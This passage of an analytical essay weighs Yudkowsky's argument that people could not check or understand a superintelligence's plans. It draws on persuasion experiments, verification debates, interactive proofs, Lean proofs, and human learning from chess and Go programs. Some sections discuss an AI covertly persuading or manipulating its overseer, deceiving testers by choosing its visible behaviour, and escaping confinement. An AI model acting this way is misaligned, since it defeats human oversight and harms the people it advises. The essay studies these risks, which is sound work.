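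Effects of this kind do exist. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* flashed red and blue light rapidly for a few seconds, and more than 600 Japanese viewers went to hospital, some with seizures. Someone who had never heard of photosensitive epilepsy could have studied every frame and expected nothing worse than a headache. But neurologists already knew about the condition. The flashes also harmed only a small share of the audience and didn't direct anyone's behavior, whereas an AI trying to escape confinement would need much finer control over what people do.

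Persuasion is the closest thing to such control that researchers have measured in detail. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

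| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the policies, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect then rose to 9.7 points, though the rise could have been chance. No human persuader in these first two experiments beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

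In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect.

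People already understand this method. Debaters have long known that a mass of evidence can win an argument, and the coached ones could see the AI doing this in its replies. They used 54% more claims afterwards but could not type fast enough to match it. The experiment's rules slowed them further, because nobody could paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

One less familiar result is that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were also barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. We can describe the method and know that it works, but Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that matters to a particular reader, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

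Researchers have also found a new regularity in human behavior that an AI could use. In studies described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw no point in arguing. This is a background fact in Yudkowsky's sense, though it can be explained in a sentence.

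### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Large effects in a paid experiment may not carry over to ordinary life. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders, or on donations in the charity experiment.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a method closer to what a scheming AI might use. The study divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard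 deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

A chatbot cannot make people sit through an open argument, so the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their result is less reassuring about an AI trying to get something from one particular person, such as its overseer. The overseer has to discuss the AI's work with it every day, so the AI doesn't have to wait for an opening the way a political campaign has to wait for voters to mention economics.

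Covert influence can be much stronger when people ask for advice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. In the published results, reported in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), this instruction raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times, and more than three-quarters of the people who received this advice still called the adviser helpful.

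These participants had no firm views and the decisions were hypothetical, so they were probably easier to persuade than voters. The worse options were also familiar, such as a product that traps the buyer in a subscription. Anyone who knew about the hidden instruction would have recognised the technique as ordinary dishonest selling, so the participants lacked a fact about the adviser's motives rather than about human psychology.

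*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's superhuman performance in persuasion studies has turned into comparable influence in the world. This is a reason to doubt that current systems have found a powerful hidden weakness in human minds, but a weaker reason to doubt that one exists, since no superintelligence has looked for it.

The experiments were not designed to find one either. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AIs to use a strategy that earlier research had already found effective, so the methods were recognisable. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. A strategy of the kind in item 36 might do neither, and instead work through some quirk of the brain that has nothing to do with reasons.

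A more direct test would let an AI search freely, within careful ethical limits, for messages that change what people do. Before seeing the results, psychologists would read the messages and predict which ones worked. If they consistently dismissed the most effective messages, but could predict new cases after learning why those messages had worked, they would be in the same position as the reader in Baghdad.

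## Checking a plan that one could not have devised

Psychologists who could not predict which messages would persuade people could still find out by sending them. Yudkowsky's fourth premise is that people cannot protect themselves from a superintelligence in a comparable way, because no check they could make on its plans beforehand would make up for the facts they lack.

### What a trial can settle

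A medieval builder who was allowed to switch on the air conditioner would soon know that it cools air, because the effect appears within minutes and the builder knows what to feel for. A failure would waste only some labour.

The same trial could miss a serious harm, as happened with real refrigerants. Early refrigerators often used poisonous or flammable fluids. In 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated one of the first fluorocarbon refrigerants by breathing in a lungful and blowing out a candle with it, which was reasonable evidence that the gas was neither very poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases of this family rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.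 Running a refrigerator for longer in 1930 could not have revealed this harm, because the damage happened many kilometres overhead and came from the combined leaks of millions of machines.

Governments agreed in 1987 to phase these gases out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. People could correct the mistake because the damage built up over decades and they noticed it in time. They could not correct the harm from a plan if it was already irreversible by the time anyone could see it.

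Trials are also poor at revealing rare harms. If a device causes a disaster once in every hundred uses on average, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that a hundred trials will show no disaster. This calculation assumes that the device behaves the same way in trials as in later use. An air conditioner cannot detect a test, but Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that a capable AI could choose its visible behaviour to deceive the people watching.

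### Machine-made designs that engineers accepted on test

Engineers already accept some designs they do not understand. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit of 1996 passed its test before anyone knew how it worked, but testing it at one temperature could not show that it would fail at others.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, and scored each candidate on its output. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio. It produced the right output by picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers, without being an oscillator. It would have failed in a room with no computers.

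More recent designs have done better. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a patch of metal on a chip would handle high-frequency radio waves, then searched for patches with the properties they wanted. The results look like random blots, unlike the regular shapes human engineers usually start from. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, has said that people cannot really understand these structures, but that the structures can work better. The team also built circuits with these structures and measured how the circuits performed.

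Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025), in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used an algorithm to design instruments that detect tiny distortions of space. Some of its unfamiliar arrangements of lasers and mirrors could observe a volume of the universe up to 50 times larger than the best existing designs could, by seeing up to about 3.7 times as far. Nobody has built one, so the designs have been tested only in simulation, and the results are only as reliable as the simulated physics. That physics is very well established, but a simulation can still have bugs, and several programs in Lehman and colleagues' collection scored well by exploiting them.

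These cases count against a sweeping version of the fourth premise. People can safely use a design they don't understand if its job is narrow, its performance is easy to measure, and failure does little damage. Doctors used general anaesthetics for over a century on much the same basis, although some patients died. The radio chips didn't have to work the first time, and they had no goal of passing their tests.

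### Is checking easier than devising?

If a trial is too dangerous, people have to judge the plan itself, which is sometimes much easier than devising it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check in a few seconds that 89 × 97 works. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of a number made by multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check the two factors in a split second, though finding them is practically impossible.

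Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this holds far beyond arithmetic. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that in practical research "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was responding to *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky argues that people could not check an AI's proposals. Christiano calls that view probably wrong and clearly overconfident.

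In item 29 of that list, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot tell from inspecting an AI's output whether its real effects will be good, because the output has to pass through a huge domain that they only partly know before it has those effects. In item 30, he argues that a plan nobody could have made must rely on something nobody knew. He concludes that people could not check any plan powerful enough for a "pivotal act", some decisive step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

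Much of this disagreement is about which plans people would need to check. Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. He expects AI systems to reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advances in alignment research and convincing demonstrations of risk. People might be able to check most of these even if item 30 is right about the single decisive plan. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it, and he thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two claims. But he also thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it until it is too late.

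In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. For example, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. He thinks people who reason from puzzles like factoring have selected problems whose answers are easy to check.

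The main answer in the discussion below his post is that a checker can refuse anything unclear. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high and receives one that is barely over can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring more precisely. Likewise, a customer can send back any program that does not obviously stop. The reader in Baghdad could safely send back the drawing under this rule and would lose only a cool room. But the rule excludes exactly the plans that the air-conditioner analogy is about, so people who follow it give up any benefits those plans might have brought.

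Wentworth worries mainly about a supplier who wants to fool the customer. He argues that writing secure software is easier than verifying that somebody else's is secure, because the checker has to consider every possible input while an attacker needs only one hidden flaw. His opponents reply that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so people could have other AI systems find and demonstrate flaws. One participant in a contest for programs with concealed malicious behaviour found that even there, laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once somebody showed it to them.

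This reply works for flaws that the other systems find and report, but as one reader objected, confirming every reported flaw does not show that none remain. Wentworth added that people would not notice flaws too subtle for them to recognise, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. Researchers can settle an argument about a software flaw by running the attack to see whether it succeeds, but carrying out a dangerous plan is what they are trying to avoid.

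### The single-hose air conditioner

In a spring 2022 dispute over a real air conditioner, Christiano and Wentworth had already argued about how well people notice faults. The dispute is a useful comparison with the medieval case because everyone involved knew the physics.

A portable single-hose air conditioner stands in the room it cools and blows room air over its hot coil and out of the window through the hose. Warm outside air leaks into the house to replace it. A unit with a second hose draws in outdoor air to cool its coil, so the room loses none of its own. Wentworth (2022) pointed out in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* that the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon had one hose and averaged 4.7 stars out of 5. None of the reviews he saw mentioned the hot air coming in. Buyers felt the cold air from the vent, as the medieval builder would, and reasonably concluded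 that the machine was working.

Wentworth used this to warn against the common hope that, if AI improves slowly enough, its developers will have time to see what goes wrong and fix it. He argued that industries fix only the problems that people notice, and that waiting a few years doesn't make the others obvious.

Christiano thought the second hose mattered less than this. A kilogram of exhaust air carries heat out of the room in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. The kilogram of outdoor air that replaces it brings some heat back. The fraction of the cooling lost is therefore

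(*T*ₒᵤₜ − *T*ᵣₒₒₘ) / (*T*ₑₓₕₐᵤₛₜ − *T*ᵣₒₒₘ).

If it is 90 °F (32 °C) outdoors and 80 °F (27 °C) in the room, and the exhaust is 130 °F (54 °C), the loss is 10/50, or 20%. Christiano estimated 25–30% after allowing for what he had read about actual products.

They also disagreed about the official American energy rating, which counts the incoming air but gives about 80% of the weight to a test in which the outdoor air is only 3 °F (1.6 °C) warmer than the room, so the leak does little harm. In *The Best Portable Air Conditioners*, the review site Your Best Digs reports little benefit from a second hose in tests at 80–90 °F, but warns that above 95 °F (35 °C) a single-hose unit will heat the room. A rating that is accurate for mild weather can therefore mislead someone shopping in a heatwave.

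Wentworth decided to test his own single-hose unit with and without a second hose made of cardboard. He published his plan and prediction beforehand in *Preregistration*. He would run the machine in a closed bedroom of about 250 square feet (23 square metres) until the temperature settled, then measure how much cooler the room was than the air outside. He was about 90% confident that this difference would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and his middle guess was that it would double. In the comments, Christiano said his own estimate implied an increase of 33–43%, because eliminating a 25–30% loss of cooling multiplies the cooling by 1/0.75 to 1/0.70. Yudkowsky commented that he was worried the cardboard hose would fail.

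*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* gives the measurements, which Wentworth took with the outdoor temperature mostly at 29–31 °C.

| Setting | Room cooler than outdoors, one hose | Room cooler than outdoors, two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fan | 11.4 °C | 12.6 °C | 10% |
| High fan | 10.4 °C | 12.3 °C | 19% |
| Machine off | 7.3 °C | 7.3 °C | None |

Both men had predicted much more. With the air conditioner off (last row), the room was still 7.3 °C cooler than outdoors, probably because adjacent rooms were cooler or because the room warmed up slowly. Most of the difference Wentworth had chosen to measure therefore did not come from the air conditioner, which explains part of the error.

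He then compared the indoor temperatures with those in the test with the machine off. By this measure, on high fan, the machine cooled the room by 1.4 °C with one hose and 2.8 °C with two, which matched his original guess. He told readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not registered it. They should be, since the same afternoon's measurements can support almost any answer between 10% and 100%, depending on the analysis. For example, subtracting 7.3 °C from each of the other figures in the table is about as natural a correction, and it gives an increase of roughly 60% on high fan and under 30% on low.

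Some readers objected that efficiency was the wrong issue. The single-hose unit had cooled the room to about 20 °C on a hot day, which is all that most buyers want. One reader counted the models at a large Dutch online shop and found that only three out of 694 had two hoses. The reader took this as a sign that the market was serving people who need cooling for a few days a year. It could equally mean that buyers do not know what they are missing, as Wentworth claimed.

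Christiano found that he had made two mistakes that roughly cancelled out. The exhaust from Wentworth's machine was much cooler than he had assumed, which makes the loss larger. But some outdoor air leaks into any house anyway, so the exhaust draws in less extra air than his formula predicted. After another reader raised the effect of humidity, he revised his estimate of the loss to 35–40%. He had overlooked the point about leaks but could see that it was right when somebody explained it, and he connected this with his view that checking is easier than devising. Wentworth still thought that buyers would pay for a $20 hose if they understood the problem.

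Neither changed his mind about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth writes that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults he would gladly have paid to remove. He thinks his disagreement with Christiano about checking explains most of their differences over AI, including whether people can safely hand alignment research to AI systems.

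The episode is weak evidence about superintelligence because Wentworth chose the example thinking it was a bad product. It shows that cold air from a vent is a poor measure of how well a machine cools a house, and that two people who knew the physics could badly mispredict an experiment they had discussed at length. The stakes were low enough for them to be wrong in public and try again. They also agreed that the machine cools the room, which is the main fact the reader in Baghdad could not have worked out.

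### How a weak checker can catch a strong liar

Interactive proofs, a method from mathematics, offer a much better way to check claims. A checker with little computing power can question a far more capable prover and detect its false claims, even if the checker could not solve the problem alone.

Suppose two switches, *x* and *y*, control a lamp that lights if at least one of them is on. If 1 means on and 0 means off, the formula *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark. Three of the four settings light the lamp, but a dishonest prover claims that all four do. The checker could try every setting here, but a hundred switches would have about 10³⁰ settings. So the checker puts numbers other than 0 and 1 into the formula, and both the checker and the prover keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

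1. The checker asks for a formula in *x* that adds up the results for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. The true one is *x* + 1. Its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 3, but the prover needs 4, so it sends a false formula, such as 2*x* + 1.
2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 37. The prover's formula gives 75, and the true one would give 38. The prover now has to defend 75.
3. The checker asks for a formula in *y* with *x* fixed at 37. The true one is 37 − 36*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 38. The prover needs 75, so it sends 37 + *y*.
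4. The checker picks a random value for *y*, say 20. The prover's formula gives 57. The checker puts 37 and 20 into the original formula and gets 37 + 20 − 740 = −683, which leaves a remainder of 24. The numbers disagree, so the prover has lied.

The false formula in the first step agrees with the true one at only one of the 101 possible values of *x*, and the same is true for *y* in the third step. The prover therefore has at most about a 2% chance of deceiving the checker, who can make that chance as small as they like by using a number larger than 101. A hundred switches would take a hundred rounds. More complicated lamps require curves instead of straight lines, but the checker's work remains manageable.

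Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems in which a prover of unlimited ability can convince a checker who has limited time and can pick random numbers. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Both limits may grow with the size of the problem, but no faster than some fixed power of it. PSPACE includes the problem of working out who can force a win in enlarged versions of some board games. A checker could therefore confirm a superior player's claim about who can force a win without being able to analyse the game.

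The method first worked for the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, it is *ad* + *bc*. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that month that VP ≠ VNP. The theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Even so, a checker needs only a modest amount of work to verify a value that a prover supplies.

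### From proofs to the physical world

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP were also written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof in its formal language. Lean checks the whole proof instead of questioning a prover, but here too the checker can be much simpler than whoever found the argument.

One example is the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents proved that they do. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

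Lean determined whether the argument was correct without a person having to follow it. This helped because such proofs can be very hard to read. According to Quanta's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof he received for a related problem "the most horrendous I have ever read". Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean to claim a theorem before they have written a readable account of it.

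People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. A reader of Computational Complexity thought a mistake there was more likely than a bug in Lean. The wording matters here because the problem has more than one official version. OpenAI's agents proved one of them, that a fluid can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it. The case with no outside force needed a different proof, which Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 with heavy help from AI, according to the mathematician Terence Tao.

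Even a correct theorem about the right equations may not describe the world. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real water is made of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast. As Quanta explains, the result therefore has no immediate practical consequences. Engineers know roughly where these equations stop being reliable because they have compared them with real fluids for over a century.

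If the senders of the medieval blueprint had attached a flawless formal proof that the machine would cool a room, the proof would have relied on premises such as that a liquid's boiling point rises with pressure and that a condensing vapour gives back its heat. Nobody in Baghdad knew these facts, so a reader there could have checked every step of the proof and still had no reason to believe its premises without experiments.

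Writing a formal statement that a plan will do no harm is even harder. A chemist who tried this for Midgley's refrigerant in 1930 would have listed poison and fire, and a valid proof would have covered only those. Similarly, one commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* says he could not check an AI's proof that a particular fridge was best for his long-term values, because he does not understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

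## Whether people can be taught what a superior mind discovers

People who cannot judge a plan because they lack the facts behind it could ask someone to teach them. That would have worked for a scholar in tenth-century Baghdad, who lacked only the knowledge, but not for a chimpanzee, which lacks the capacity to understand it. If the fifth premise of Yudkowsky's argument is true, we would be in the chimpanzee's position relative to a superintelligence.

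### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks we would always resemble the scholar. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any other mind could explain. He relies on Alan Turing's discovery that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Deutsch assumes that every brain, human or alien, obeys physical laws that such a computer could simulate. An alien's understanding would then be a computation that people could reproduce with enough time and paper. The alien might think faster and remember more, but people could use machines to make up for both. Deutsch concludes that anyone who believes other minds can understand explanations that ours never could is in effect appealing to the supernatural.

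The weak step in Deutsch's argument is from carrying out a computation to understanding it. With enough extra memory, the processor in a washing machine could run any program, including a simulation of Deutsch's brain, but nobody would say that the processor understood quantum physics. Turing's result shows only that people can understand in the pencil-and-paper sense, which Yudkowsky sets aside as trivial. Deutsch also needs the claim that any mind able to create explanations can eventually work out the reasons behind any answer. He can point to many strange things that people have come to understand, such as relativity, but these are all successes, and if some things are beyond us, we may not know what they are.

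Differences between people also pose a difficulty for Deutsch's view. Many people never learn quantum mechanics, even with good teachers. Deutsch could reply that they lack time or interest, and nobody can test this by giving them a thousand years. But if learning an explanation would take someone longer than a lifetime, they can't learn it in practice.

### McGinn's cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued the opposite in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand the theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason why another kind of mind could not grasp things that people cannot.

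McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know about their own consciousness through introspection, which gives them no information about brain cells, and about brains through the senses, which present only objects in space. He thinks concepts built from either source will never describe the property that connects the brain to consciousness. He does not think this property is supernatural, and a differently built mind might find it obvious.

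The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it cannot understand the question. People can at least ask how a brain produces consciousness. This is a good point against the comparison, though a short question sometimes has a very hard answer. McGinn's argument about concepts seems weaker. Physicists have formed many concepts, such as the quantum state, that resemble nothing people perceive. They did so by inventing mathematics and testing what follows from it.

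People have also been too quick to declare things unknowable. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Lord Kelvin, a founder of thermodynamics, who wrote in 1903 that biologists were once more accepting a "vital principle" in living things, beyond physical and chemical forces. The page also gives a reason to expect that people can solve such mysteries. Fire burns in much the same way in many places, which suggests a common cause that people can learn, even if nobody will ever predict the path of each ember. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to intelligence, which they believe people could understand in principle. It also applies to a superintelligence's discoveries, because a method that works repeatedly must depend on some regularity.

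Yudkowsky and Soares do not need the fifth premise for their main conclusion. As the book's website points out, a superhuman machine could kill people whether or not they could understand it. The premise matters more to anyone who hopes to use such a machine safely by having it explain its plans.

### Bounded and unbounded superintelligence

David Manheim, who works on AI policy and catastrophic risk, distinguishes between bounded and unbounded superintelligence. A bounded superintelligence would do things much better than people but in ways they could mostly follow, just as a superhuman chess program still plays chess. An unbounded one would reach levels that people could not understand at all. Manheim is unsure whether the unbounded kind is possible and thinks the answer may depend on the domain. A city designed by a superintelligence would have to make sense to its residents to be a good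 city. But a superintelligent composer might write music that sounds like static to us, and we might be unable to tell whether it was any good.

One reader replied that people could test whether the static had any structure by checking whether other programs could predict or compress it. If the programs could, people would know there was something to understand, although they still wouldn't understand it.

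The same reader doubted that chess is as easy to follow as Manheim suggests. For positions with only a few pieces left, computers have worked out perfect play by going through every possibility. Some wins take more than 500 moves, and the chess writer Tim Krabbé said a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. The only reason for a particular move may be that all the others take longer or fail.

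Manheim answered that this kind of knowledge comes from exhaustive search rather than intelligence. The physical world is too large to search that way, so a superintelligence would need shortcuts, and he worries that these could be intuitions people cannot share.

A shortcut is easier to teach than a list of every case, but it can still be too long for a person to learn. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that plays at grandmaster level and stores its skill in 270 million numbers. That is far fewer than the number of possible chess positions, but a person reading out one number a second would need more than eight years to finish and would learn no chess.

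They also looked for human chess ideas inside the network, such as control of the centre. They could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. This is reasonable, but a network may also drop information it no longer needs when it is close to choosing a move. Human ideas are therefore a poor guide to the deeper layers, but this result doesn't settle whether people could learn the ideas that replace them.

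A mathematical proof can be too long for any person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their computer proof took up 200 terabytes, and one person reading day and night would need over 300,000 years to finish it. Every step is elementary logic, and a large enough group could share the reading, but no member would learn why the limit is 7,824.

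Deutsch allows for this, since he says people are limited by time and memory. But for someone who has to approve a plan by Friday, an explanation that takes 300,000 years is no more useful than one that humans could not understand even in principle.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess players have tried to learn directly from a superior player, AlphaZero, in an experiment that Schut and colleagues first described in 2023. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account.

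The researchers began by searching AlphaZero for concepts they had not specified beforehand. The program chooses a move by comparing many possible continuations, so they looked for patterns in its internal activity that were stronger along the continuation it chose than along those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using positions that illustrated it. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the remainder, because those patterns did not seem to be new to people. Fewer than 18 in every thousand survived both stages. Many of the rejected candidates may have been meaningless or may have applied to only one position, so their rejection does not show that people could not learn them.

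The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
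| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but that is too small for scores that rose for eight concepts and fell for two. The usual calculation across 13 concepts gives at least 0.3. The gain is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

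No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles. The researchers say the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, but they think this is less likely with experienced players because they look for unusual ideas all the time.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, which makes up for the apparent waste of time. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. After studying this concept, the grandmaster solved two of four puzzles, up from none of four before.

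A chess player can follow this once somebody points it out, but the researchers find it harder to say what the puzzles based on this concept have in common. They describe it roughly as using tactics to improve the position of the pieces, and admit that their description may miss much of the concept. The grandmasters learned it from examples, not from a stated rule. A person could learn to recognise an AI's good plans in the same way and still be unable to explain to a colleague why one of them is good.

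### Human Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides much more evidence. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo's play had made him question human creativity and whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Within about a year, players could study strong programs at home.

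*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have made. The smaller the difference, the better the human move. By this measure, professionals hardly improved for 66 years, then improved sharply after 2016.

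They also began to play unfamiliar sequences earlier in the game. The researchers call a move novel if it is the first in a game to produce a sequence that no earlier recorded game contains. Before AlphaGo, a novel move lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than a familiar move did. Afterwards, the difference was under 0.1 points. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points, so novel moves improved by about 1.1. These amounts are small for a single move, but a player makes about thirty moves in the part of the game the study covers.

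Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation in several ways. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, and by that stage almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's recommended line, which a memorised sequence would not have prepared them for.

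These tests are good evidence that professionals learned something general. But KataGo judged the moves, so players could have improved their scores a little by copying the programs' choices even where these were no better than their own. Professionals also still lose to the best programs in ordinary play, so they have learned only part of what makes the programs strong. The rest may be calculation that no human could do during a game, or ideas that nobody has yet extracted from the programs.

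### Mathematicians and AI proofs in 2026

A Go player can imitate a good move without knowing why it works, but a mathematician who rewrites a proof has to understand it. In two cases from 2026, experts did this with ideas from AI.

The first concerns two standard problems in computer science. In 3SUM, a computer has to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The method that students learn takes about *n*² steps. The other problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of places in a network of *n* places. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps. After decades of failing to do substantially better, researchers adopted the hypothesis that nobody could, and used it to argue that many other problems were hard.

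In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refute both hypotheses with methods that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. An internal model of Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some constructions in cryptography, but it developed the algorithm instead, producing 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) with no human input.

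People already knew how to turn both problems into calculating selected entries of a very large table. Suppose the table has *N* rows and *N* columns, each entry takes *D* multiplications, and *N*²/√*D* of the entries are needed. Calculating them one by one takes about *N*²√*D* steps. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 fills in the whole table in slightly more than *N*² steps by repeatedly splitting the problem into smaller ones. The new algorithm solves only the smaller problems that lead to needed entries. Many entries share the same smaller problems, so if *D* is small enough compared with *N*, the work falls to about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps, which is fewer than the number of entries in the table.

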